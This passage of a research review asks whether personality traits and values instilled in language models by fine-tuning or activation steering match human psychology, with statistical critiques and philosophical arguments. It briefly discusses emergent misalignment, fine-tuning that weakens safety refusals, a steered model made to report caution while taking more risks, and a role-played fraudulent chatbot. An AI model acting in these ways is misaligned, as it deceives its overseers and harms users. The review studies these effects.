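| Agreeableness | Detail management | 54% | 50% | 37% |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41% | 45% | 52% |
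| Extraversion | Conversational skill | 59% | 59% | 54% |
| Neuroticism | Rule-following | 61% | 56% | 46% |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| Openness | Adaptability | 49% | 61% | 63% |
| Openness | Responsibility management | 64% | 57% | 51% |

Steering a single feature evidently changes several behaviors, and the changes differ by trait. Some scores rose and others fell, so steering did more than damage the model, which would have lowered every score. Making the model nicer would not easily explain the losses on detail management either.

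The match with human psychology is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues list no predictions made before the results. They describe each pattern and then cite human studies that resemble it, as Choi and colleagues did for values. They suggest that neuroticism raised social warmth by making the model's writing more emotionally expressive. They do not explain why extraversion lowered conversational skill.

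There were also many results to choose from. The tables include 28 abilities, which makes 140 combinations with the five traits, but they show scores for only 67. Four abilities have identical scores, to four decimal places, under extraversion and neuroticism steering, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error. Some tests also seem very short. The largest gain for extraversion was in artistic skill, from 46% to 77%, which was probably a rise from 6 to 10 correct answers out of 13.

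Of the abilities tested, ethical competence is the closest to the antisocial behavior covered in the meta-analysis by Jones and colleagues. Steering the model from low to high agreeableness raised its ethical competence score by 3 points, and doing the same for conscientiousness raised it by 18, both in the direction the human links predict. But the score also rose by 6 points for neuroticism, which is linked to more antisocial behavior in people, and fell by 27 for extraversion, which has no clear link to it. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports another possible reversal in one model, where the conscientiousness direction points away from refusing requests more than any other trait's and only the neuroticism direction points toward refusing.

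### Fourteen matches out of nineteen

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used theories of human personality to predict that openness, conscientiousness and extraversion would raise test scores and neuroticism would lower them. They raised or lowered the activity of individual neurons associated with each trait, rather than adding a direction to the model's activations. They tested eight models on six benchmarks covering reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Of 19 comparisons, 14 went the way they predicted.

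If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the probability of 14 or more matches would be:

$$P(X \ge 14) = \frac{1}{2^{19}}\sum_{k=14}^{19}\binom{19}{k} = \frac{16{,}664}{524{,}288} \approx 0.032$$

The sum counts the ways to get 14 to 19 matches, and $2^{19}$ is the number of possible outcomes. So at least 14 matches would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which would meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

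But the comparisons are not independent, because they use the same models and questions, and one intervention can shift many scores together. On average, the high version of a trait scored higher than the low version by 11.2 points for openness, 10.4 for extraversion, 6.5 for agreeableness and 5.8 for conscientiousness. Perhaps lowering these traits damages the models more than raising them does. Low extraversion, for instance, cut scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 39.5 points. Such damage would make the predictions for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion all come true, even if none of them were right about personality.

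If the comparisons for each trait are either all right or all wrong, the four traits with a clear prediction are roughly equivalent to four coin tosses, and the probability of getting all four right by chance is 1 in 16. If openness, conscientiousness and extraversion also share a single cause, there are effectively only two tosses, and the probability rises to 1 in 4.

Much of the effect may not depend on which trait the researchers chose. In the four models of similar size, all ten settings (high and low for each trait) raised the average score for following instructions by 11 to 15 points and lowered the average score on the hard reasoning tasks.

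The count of 14 is also hard to check because Chen and colleagues don't list the 19 comparisons. They report that openness and conscientiousness each matched on 7 of 8 benchmarks, although they used only six. Those two traits would account for all 14 matches, but the paper also reports that neuroticism matched 57% of the time.

The extraversion result also contradicts that of Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reasoned better with *low* extraversion. Yet both teams considered their results consistent with human findings.

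### Self-report and behavior in risk-taking

Models' descriptions of themselves often don't predict what they do. This could happen because the questionnaire and the task are in separate prompts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this by adding the same direction to a model's activations during both the questionnaire and the task.

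The researchers used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. To measure behavior, they had the models choose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. For self-report, the models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks. The researchers built steering directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups, and compared each direction's effect with the effects of random directions. The numbers below are median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. The researchers counted an effect only if it was above 3.5.

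| What the direction came from | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the task | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles of risk-takers | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions from descriptions of people, which are the closest to what psychologists call a trait, changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests and behavior in none of 40. The behavior tests could have missed a human-sized effect, since Big Five traits predict specific behavior only weakly in people. But the effect on self-report was clear, and stronger steering did not change behavior either.

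Only the directions from task instructions moved both, and this depended largely on wording. One of the instructions was to turn over as many cards as possible, so the direction may represent choosing a large number rather than a taste for risk. Removing such surface cues from the directions left only 32% of the effect on behavior.

The directions built from the model's own choices had the strongest effects, but they don't look like a trait either. A direction built from one of the two tasks kept only 7% of its effect on the other, whereas a general risk-taking trait should affect choices with both cards and balloons.

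The directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behavior, so adding one to a model's activations adds almost none of the other. Kocielnik and colleagues could combine the two kinds to make a model report more caution while taking more risk. They conclude that agreement between a model's self-report and its behavior is weak evidence that both come from a shared disposition.

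In other studies too, steering did not change every measure of a trait in the same way. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built Big Five directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from its descriptions of 406 fictional characters. Steering toward extraversion changed which statements the model picked to describe itself, but its open-ended answers hardly changed, and a character description in the prompt eliminated the effect. When Sun and Zhang added a forgiveness vector, another model rated the responses as more forgiving. But the steered model sent less money in a game with a partner who had broken its trust, and explained that small amounts were a careful way to rebuild confidence.

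Steering can show that one internal change affects several behaviors, as it did for altruism and for the features Zhang and colleagues studied. No such common cause appeared for risk-taking, which had the strictest test.

### A tendency of the model or the concept of a trait

Even a direction that changes many behaviors may not represent the trait it is named after. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built directions for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, persistence and deference. All five mainly changed whether the model acted by itself or asked the user, and even the deference direction made it ask less often.

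*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark fixed in advance, the order of values in Schwartz's circle. The paper built directions for 20 narrower values and checked whether neighbors on the circle had similar directions and opposites had opposing ones. With the best method, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.51 in a base model and 0.33 in its instruction-trained version. Directions optimized to produce the desired answers steered about as well but had almost none of this structure, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction captures the value itself.

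A model's trait directions may match how people link traits and still encode only what the model knows about those traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B with volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Traits that people tend to see in the same characters had similar directions in the model, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 without near-synonyms. Trait scores computed from characters' quoted lines using these directions had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings.

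This matches well with how people *judge* personality. A reader can recognize cruelty in a character without being cruel, and a model needs the same knowledge to continue a novel. Adding the direction might then work much like a prompt, making the model write as a cruel person would. Geng and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the model uses this structure.

Sun and Zhang made a second altruism vector from the model's expectations of other players. It had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what others would give. If both vectors encoded only the general idea of altruism, they should have worked about equally well, so the model seems to represent the speaker's own altruism partly separately from everyone else's. But the speaker can be any character the model is writing, so this doesn't show that altruism is a stable tendency of the model.

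## Other explanations for a match with human data, and tests that separate them

A trait and a behavior can correlate in both people and models for reasons that have little to do with a shared psychology. The questions about the trait and the behavior may mean nearly the same thing. The model may have learned what people with the trait are said to do, and imitate it. The training data may happen to connect the two, or any fine-tuning may make the model more harmful. If none of these explains the match, the model may have acquired a tendency organized as it is in people. Several explanations can each account for part of the same result, so a good test has to estimate how much each one contributes.

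### Shared wording

Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, use this example to show how answers can correlate just because of what the statements mean. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, express the idea as a product:

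$$\rho_{12} = \beta_1\,\beta_2$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how strongly two judgments depend on the same fact. Suppose a person's usual lateness affects judgments of their punctuality with a weight of 0.9 and judgments of their reliability with a weight of 0.6. The two judgments then correlate at $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, although only one fact is involved.

Psychologists have long argued about how much of personality research this explains. In 1931, Newcomb published observations of 30 boys at a summer camp. *Personality Traits: Fact or Fiction?* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) reprints some of his figures. In records made on the spot, loud expressions of delight or disapproval barely correlated with talking a lot at the table (0.08). In later ratings of the same boys, the correlation was 0.92.

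The anthropologists Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this kind. They compared three tables of correlations or similarities between types of behavior: one from immediate records, one from ratings made later from memory, and one from how similar people thought the words for the behaviors were. On average, the table from word meanings correlated at 0.75 with the table from memory ratings, but at 0.26 with the table from immediate records. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that raters use the meanings of words to fill in what they can't remember, which they called systematic distortion. They accepted that people differ in stable ways, but not that those differences are organized into the traits that raters report.

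Critics replied that the immediate records were flawed. Observers usually had to put each act in a single category, so an act recorded as advice could not also count as a suggestion. In one of Shweder and D'Andrade's own studies, advising and suggesting correlated at 0.00 in the records and at 0.51 in the memory ratings.

Romer and Revelle tested this objection with eight graduate students, who read 32 statements about fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". For each statement, four students picked the best-fitting of eight traits, and the other four rated it on all eight. Later, all the students rated the men from memory. When students had picked one trait, their immediate records matched the word meanings less well than their memory ratings did (0.40 against 0.67), as in the earlier studies. When they had rated all eight, the immediate records matched about as well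 as the memory ratings (0.71 against 0.63). So the recording method can create the appearance of distortion. But the students only read trait words, so the experiment can't show how real behavior is organized.

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1987) studied real behavior in *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* by filming eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Some judges assigned each act to only one of 16 categories, while others rated how typical it was of each of the 16. The typicality ratings agreed much better with estimates that other judges made after watching a whole discussion. One act can be an example of several kinds of behavior, which the researchers call systematic overlap.

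When measures of a trait and a behavior overlap, the correlation between them is accurate but uninformative. If a shove counts as both disagreeable and aggressive, disagreeableness and aggression will correlate in people and models that shove. Some of the human links probably arise this way, and a model could match them for the same trivial reason.

### Predicting survey results from text

Arnulf and colleagues measured how well text alone can predict the correlations in a survey. They used two algorithms to score how similar every pair of survey statements is in meaning. One uses data on which words occur in the same newspaper and business articles, and the other uses a dictionary-like database. They then compared these scores with the correlations between people's answers to the statements in four Norwegian samples.

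| Survey topic | Respondents | Variation in correlations explained by text |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 in a financial company | 79% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 at a research agency | 53% |
| Leadership, job attitudes and work outcomes | 981 in the armed forces | 47% |
| Big Five | 5,332 business students | 0.4% |

The first three figures are somewhat inflated. *semanticfa* (2026) points out that they come from equations fitted to the same answers they explain. The algorithms also couldn't distinguish a statement from its negation, so in the leadership survey the researchers used leadership theory to decide which correlations should be negative.

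Text scores also predicted links between supposed causes and effects, such as leadership and work effort. In the research agency, motivation seemed to account for the link between leadership and effort, and the text scores alone produced the same pattern. Similarly, if a model's questionnaire answers showed the path found in Duisburg, from values through attitudes to violence, the wording of the questions might explain it.

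Personality research could still explain a match despite the failure on the Big Five, because newer methods do much better. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a small language model to predict the correlation between any two survey statements. They registered its predictions for 246 new statements before collecting answers, and used 387 respondents in the main analysis. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for pairs of statements and at 0.84 for pairs of whole scales. Accuracy was lowest for social attitudes (0.34) and highest for statements about work (0.75).

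Before this training, the same model reached only 0.33 for pairs of statements. One reason is that it rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" than to "I make friends easily". Hommel and Arslan corrected this by training the model on contradictions, then trained it on tens of thousands of correlations from real surveys. The improvement therefore comes partly from learning how people answer, not just from how the statements are worded.

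Value questionnaires are at least as exposed to this problem. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) converted the 57 statements of a Schwartz questionnaire into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then subtracted the average embedding to remove what all the statements had in common. Although these embeddings were made from the statements alone, they explained 55% of the variation in how similar the values appear in people's answers, and they roughly reproduced the value circle. Yehudai and colleagues report that their value-prompted models also reproduce the circle, with an average score of about 0.83 out of 1, but much of that structure may already be in the questions.

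### Checking for shared wording

If wording explains a match, the match should be best where the trait and outcome texts are most similar, and it should vanish where they have nothing in common. Researchers can check the first prediction without running their models again. They need the human correlations (H), the model correlations (M) and the text similarity (T) for the same list of trait-outcome pairs. The partial correlation then gives the agreement between people and models that text similarity can't account for:

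$$r_{HM\cdot T} = \frac{r_{HM} - r_{HT}\,r_{MT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HT}^2)(1 - r_{MT}^2)}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the human and model results correlate at 0.70, and text similarity correlates at 0.70 with the human results and 0.80 with the model results. After controlling for text similarity, the correlation between the human and model results is 0.14 divided by 0.43, or about 0.33, which is less than half of the original 0.70.

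Paraphrasing the questions is a weak check for a match caused by their shared meaning, because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. In the questionnaire studied in *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), statements about the same concept were more similar to each other than statements about different concepts, and 84% of this difference remained after paraphrasing.

It is better to count what a model does, such as how many cards it turns over, than to ask whether it is daring. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared established questionnaires with an alternative set of items. In the established questionnaires, texts about the same trait or value were clearly more alike than texts about different ones, and stimulation and hedonism were among the most repetitive values. In the alternative set, the difference in similarity was close to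 zero. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argued that such overlap affects words for concrete behavior less than it affects trait words.

### Knowledge of people

A model trained on text about thrill-seekers can write like one, so it could match the human data without having any lasting preference for thrills. It may have learned how thrill-seekers behave from psychology papers, which report what researchers found, or from novels and online arguments, which reflect what people believe.

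Language models have learned how human personality traits correlate. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) took 249 pairs of personality statements and asked 254 laypeople, 272 academics in psychology and related fields, and two language models to guess how strongly people's answers to the two statements in a pair correlate.

| Who guessed | Average error of one guesser | Correlation of median guesses with the truth |
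|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Claude 3 Opus had a lower average error than every layperson and 95% of the academics. But each group's median guesses for the pairs predicted the pattern of correlations better than the models did. The models' advantage was mostly in estimating how large such correlations usually are. Both models are from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

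The laypeople were only guessing, but their combined guesses came very close to the real pattern, at 0.88. The researchers had deliberately included many strongly positive and strongly negative pairs, which makes a high figure easier to reach. Even so, relying on profile agreement is risky, because a model that acted out only popular beliefs could get a high score. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory*, Borkenau and Ostendorf similarly report that people's beliefs about which behaviors go together closely matched the correlations in what the men did in their filmed discussions.

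A model can also apply this knowledge to an individual. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them fill in nine other questionnaires as each person would. The correlations between the questionnaires closely resembled those in the human data. Only the answers given to the models varied from person to person, not any trait of the models themselves.

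A model may also match human data because its training data included the test itself. Hommel and Arslan suspect that the training data of commercial models includes many standard questionnaires from the internet, where statements from the same scale appear side by side. This would make the models look better on old questionnaires than on new ones.

A model that acts from beliefs should also show links that are too strong. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) compared correlations between trait words in 18 language models with those in human ratings. The directions were very similar, but the models' correlations were much larger. Poor estimates of link sizes can't fully explain this, since the models in the guessing study estimated typical sizes well. A model can apparently estimate that a link is weak and still write a character in whom it is strong, as happened with the risk-taking agents of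 Okada and colleagues.

### The content of the training data

Fine-tuning data can link a trait to a behavior by accident, as the arguments about preventing violence may have done for power. Such a link should change when researchers express the same trait through different texts, and it should appear in any base model trained on the same texts. If the link instead comes from knowledge of people already in the base model, it should mostly survive a change of fine-tuning data but may differ between base models.

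Even large collections of ordinary text differ in the links they contain. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, applied their text method to three kinds of source. Business journalism best predicted how people answered questions about leadership, press releases were best for questions about organizational results, and general newspapers seemed best for motivation. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, the model BERT-Clinical produced noticeably weaker correlations between trait words than the other models, and another, Toxic, arranged the words along a single dimension.

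### A general weakening of safety training

Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's trained refusals, and Arora and colleagues warn that even training on positive or neutral values can make a model less safe. If training on any trait makes a model more harmful, then every trait that predicts antisocial behavior in people will seem to predict it in models too.

This explanation can produce differences between traits if some traits require more training than others. Suppose a chatbot already rates benevolence near the top of the scale. Training it to rate benevolence at 1 then changes the model much more than training it to rate benevolence at 6. If refusals weaken in proportion to the change, the models low in benevolence will be the most harmful, just as people low in benevolence are, even if benevolence has no effect on harm in the models.

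Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions and found more openness, more agreeableness and less neuroticism in the trained versions' self-reports. Disagreeable or neurotic profiles are therefore further from a chatbot's starting point. To test whether this distance explains the harm, researchers can measure how far trait training moved each model, for example by the size of the change in its weights, and check whether that predicts harm better than the trait does.

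This explanation can't easily account for Choi and colleagues' results, because they probably started from a base model. A related alternative is emergent misalignment, in which training brings out a villainous character.

### A tendency organized as in people

On this explanation, conditioning changes something in the model that influences many behaviors, and these behaviors relate to each other and to the trait as they do in people. The match with human data should then hold with new wording, datasets and base models, and sham training should not produce it. The match should also hold for little-known facts about people.

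Evidence that models' tendencies are organized like humans' is mixed. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the values expressed in text that models wrote and tested whether Schwartz's four groups of values described the pattern. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.56. The Norwegian students' answers to the Big Five questionnaire scored 0.85, which Arnulf and colleagues considered poor. Matching the models' values to Schwartz's by text similarity may have introduced errors, but such a low score suggests that the value circle describes models' questionnaire answers better than their writing.

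In the self-descriptions of instruction-trained models, Han and colleagues found that higher self-regulation went with more openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with less neuroticism. They note that these links mostly have the same direction as in people. However, the strongest positive link was with extraversion, for which human studies disagree. A simpler possible explanation for the links is favorable self-presentation. Leising and colleagues list liking as one cause of correlated judgments, because someone who likes a person rates them well on everything. Similarly, a model trained to present itself favorably would give itself high scores on every desirable trait.

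### Which tests researchers have run

**Different wording.** Han and colleagues came closest to removing shared wording, with tasks such as the card game. Their near-chance result fits the idea that shared wording explains much of the better agreement on questionnaires, but the narrow range of traits could also explain the result.

**Sham traits and unrelated training.** A sham trait is one that should have no connection with the behavior, such as liking the color green. Merzouk and colleagues came closest to using one. They trained models on unrelated traits and on reversed or shuffled answers, and compliance with harmful requests could still fall almost to zero. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated datasets. Nie and colleagues and Lulla and colleagues used controls with the same kind of statements as the main training.

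**Several base models and datasets.** Lulla and colleagues used seven base models but only one set of statements for each trait, so their result isn't specific to one model but could depend on those statements. When Nie and colleagues changed the model and, for two values, the wording as well, the effect of a value sometimes reversed. No study discussed so far trained many models on several independent datasets for the same trait and compared the results with human data.

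Okada and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of effect sizes, because people and agents played the same game. Most other studies report only the direction of effects or profile agreement.

**Links on which popular belief is wrong.** Testing models on links that most people get wrong is the most direct way to separate acting from a human-like tendency, but none of the experiments on conditioned models was designed to do this. Suitable links shouldn't be hard to find. Schoenegger and colleagues sorted correlations into negative (below −0.1), near zero, and positive (above 0.1), and the laypeople's median guess was in the wrong group for 53 of the 249 pairs. To find such links between traits and behaviors, researchers would first have to ask people what they expect and compare the answers with human data. Those data should also be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise a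 model could answer correctly because the study was in its training data, as might happen with the finding that white-collar offenders are unusually conscientious.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train chatbots to be thrill-seeking to different degrees. They measure how the chatbots answer a questionnaire about adventures, whether they help plan a fight, and whether they cheat for a trivial bonus. The researchers also train a second set of chatbots, just as intensively, to like the color green.

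Each number in the table is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the trait rises by one standard deviation. Both standard deviations are those among people, so the figures for people and models are comparable. All the numbers are invented, including the ones for people.

| | Adventure questionnaire | Help with a fight | Trivial cheating | Fight or cheating after sham training |
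|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real link in people | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| What most people believe | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| *Predictions for models* | | | | |
| Shared wording | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting out popular beliefs | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Content of dataset A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Content of dataset B | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| General weakening | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
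| Human-like tendency | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

The questionnaire does little to separate the explanations, because all but one predict a clear positive effect. The test of help with a fight rules out shared wording, but the remaining explanations could all produce a positive effect. Cheating is the only test on which popular belief and the human data differ.

Now suppose the thrill-seeking models score 0.45 on the questionnaire, 0.40 on help with a fight and 0.12 on cheating, and that sham training also raised both help with a fight and cheating by 0.20. Subtracting the sham effect leaves 0.20 for the fight and −0.08 for cheating, almost exactly the human figures, even though the unadjusted cheating score seems to favor popular belief. The subtraction is valid only if the two effects add up and the sham training weakened the models as much as the real training did. The researchers would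 also need to repeat the experiment with a second dataset, because the first might produce these numbers by accident.

The number of models needed depends mostly on how wrong popular belief is. Without subtracting a sham effect, telling an effect of 0.40 from one of −0.10 takes about 30 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Telling −0.10 from zero takes about 800. Subtracting a sham effect adds uncertainty, which doubles the number needed for each kind of training. Models that share a base and a dataset aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher still. Researchers should therefore look for links on which popular belief is badly wrong, preferably ones that are strong in people.

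## What a real transfer would show about a model's psychology

Suppose the match between conditioned models and people survived every check, including new wording, new datasets, several base models and sham training. It would then be tempting to argue as follows:

1. In people, a trait explains why certain behaviors go together.
2. In models conditioned on that trait, the same behaviors go together.
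3. Similar effects have similar causes.
4. So the conditioned models have the trait.

How much this argument establishes depends largely on what a trait is, and psychologists disagree about that even for people.

### Causes or summaries

On one view, a trait is something in a person that causes their behavior:

$$x_j = \lambda_j\,\theta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's level of the trait, $x_j$ is how much they show behavior $j$, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the trait affects that behavior, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else that affects it. If callousness is the only link between insults and cheating, the two correlate across people in general but not among people who are equally callous.

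On another view, a trait only summarizes behavior. Calling someone callous is then like calling a city rainy, which helps people decide whether to pack an umbrella but doesn't explain the rain. Borsboom and his colleagues developed an alternative to both views, in which behaviors, feelings and beliefs affect each other directly, forming a network. A teenager who fights may lose peaceful friends, spend more time with people who fight, and come to care more about status, which leads to more fights. Fighting, spending time with people who fight, and caring about status then go together even though no single trait produces them.

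If callousness is only a summary of behavior, it isn't a cause that people and models could share. But this view makes it easier to argue that models have traits, because any model that reliably behaves callously would then be callous. We just couldn't infer anything from that about what happens inside the model.

A common cause and a network can produce the same correlations, so settling the dispute takes other evidence, and interventions can help. If callousness is a common cause of insults and cheating, making someone insult people more without making them more callous should not change how much they cheat. In a network, they might cheat more too. Nobody can do this cleanly with people, but steering comes close in models. So far, the results differ by trait. A single feature strongly affects emergent misalignment, which suggests a common cause, while risk-taking directions taken from one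 game barely affected choices in another. Ordinary training is less precise than steering, because training a model to insult people may work by making it more callous.

### Whether models show the same pattern

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a trait can appear as very different acts that serve the same purpose. As Zhang and colleagues explain, an agreeable person might offer comfort in one situation and compromise in another. The same act can also serve different purposes. For example, someone may donate out of kindness or to gain status. A model therefore shows the human pattern only if its behavior changes with the situation roughly as people's does.

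Results from Han and colleagues suggest that the pattern in models can depend on how they got the trait. Under neutral prompts, self-regulation was positively associated with agreeableness and openness. But when some models were prompted to be disciplined, lower agreeableness and lower openness helped identify them. That analysis compared models with the same scores on the other traits, so it may exaggerate the reversal. If the link between discipline and agreeableness does reverse, it's hard to say which pattern belongs to the trait.

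One could reply that this counts against the questionnaires rather than the trait. People also misjudge themselves, but psychologists don't conclude that people have no personality. The reply would be convincing if a model's actions were consistent across tasks even when its self-descriptions were not. Stability over time also matters. Han and colleagues cite research in which the effects of persona prompts often faded over long interactions.

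### Similar effects from different causes

Similar behavior can have different causes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that plays 20 questions and has to think of an object for the user to guess. A person picks an object at the start and answers accordingly. The chatbot only needs to keep each answer consistent with its earlier ones. At the end, it names an object that fits them all, just as a person would. But if the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it had not chosen one beforehand.

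A conditioned model's apparent taste for thrills might be like that object. This could be true even if the taste carried over to new situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares language models to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly even when improvising in unfamiliar scenes.

The best reply is that models resemble people for a reason. Language models learn to predict what people write, which depends on what people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Learning to predict human writing could therefore teach a model something about the psychology that produces it.

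But keeping track of David's ambition is different from being ambitious. A computer that simulates a calculator does add, but one that simulates a storm produces no rain, and traits could resemble either case. If a trait is only a way of processing situations and choosing actions, simulating it well enough may amount to having it, but if it also requires feelings or a body, even a perfect simulation wouldn't be enough.

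### A role that the model plays

Shanahan and colleagues would say that the trait belongs to a character. On their view, the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues. They would see a model that writes Machiavellian text as playing a schemer, without using the character for its own ends.

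This explains why the same model can be generous under one prompt and cruel under another. Its implications for fine-tuning are less clear. An actor stops playing a part when the show ends, but a model whose weights have changed may play the same part in every conversation, which would make the distinction between actor and role much less useful. Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models and acknowledge that the distinction may start to break down after fine-tuning.

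They also warn that calling a chatbot's behavior "role-play" doesn't make it harmless. If a chatbot can send email or access a bank account, a fraudulent character it plays can cost someone real money.

### A character that training selects

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop a similar idea into a theory of training. They propose that training a base model to be a chatbot selects and refines the Assistant, one of the characters the model can already simulate. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. They expect the model to become more like that character.

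This explains some odd results. Training a model to use outdated names for birds can lead it to say the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century would. Training a model on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment if the user's messages explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request suggests an obedient programmer rather than a malicious one. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

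Lulla and colleagues gave their Dark Triad models a system prompt that described them as trained to simulate personality profiles, so the models could have given nasty answers because they were playing a role. Running the same tests without that prompt would show whether the models had become nastier or only better at playing nasty people.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the Assistant character's traits, in this case its preferences, may also affect text the model writes as someone else. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a horrifying one if it landed tails, and had the model complete the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions of this test.

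Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. Some of it might come from goals outside any character, or from a mechanism that selects which character to use. They attribute many inhuman mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. That is reasonable for arithmetic. But if humanlike behavior is taken as evidence for the theory and inhuman behavior is only ever treated as failed simulation, very little could count against the theory.

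### A pattern that is enough by itself

Some philosophers think that having a mental state just means having a reliable pattern of behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two versions of this idea. Dispositionalists ask whether a system tends to act as something with certain beliefs and desires would. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, ask whether those beliefs and desires would make its behavior rational. One example is a simulated character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, it is hard to explain what connects the character's many conversations that day or how the party gradually took shape.

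These theories are about beliefs and desires, but they extend naturally to traits, which psychologists often define as tendencies. They also make the argument from shared behavior much stronger, because it no longer depends on a hidden cause. However, they require a pattern across everything a system does, so a match on one questionnaire and two games would not be enough.

The philosopher Chalmers avoids part of the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by calling models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but offers it only as a convenient term, not as a theory of what beliefs are. Similarly, one could call a model quasi-agreeable if agreeableness predicts what it does, and leave open whether it is really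 agreeable.

Chalmers also argues that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, it is odd to ask whether it has a trait that lasts for years. A prompted trait could last for the entity's whole existence, which might be only ten minutes. A fine-tuned trait would be shared by thousands of separate entities, like the temperament of a dog breed.

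### A concept that needs new validation

Some people doubt that words such as "agreeable" mean anything definite when applied to a model. Psychologists derived the Big Five from descriptions that go together in people, who have bodies, memories and reputations to protect. The same five dimensions may not describe how models differ. Han and colleagues cite some researchers who attribute models' personality scores to training data, prompts or leaked questionnaires, and others who consider the scores meaningful. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods shape what models write more than how they are disposed to act.

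Skeptics can accept that models may have stable tendencies and still ask researchers to observe models in many situations, find out which behaviors go together, and only then check whether the pattern resembles a human trait. This is a fair demand, but it shouldn't be stricter for models than for people. If a human concept predicts a model's new behavior better than the alternatives do, that is a form of validation.

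### What the researchers conclude

Yehudai and colleagues are the most cautious about what happens inside their models. They call the models' values "probabilistic patterns derived from data" and warn that users may mistake consistency for consciousness. They also describe the models as "viable proxies for simulating human populations", which is compatible with that caution because a proxy only has to give the right answers. But matching patterns are not enough to support the claim that the models are viable proxies.

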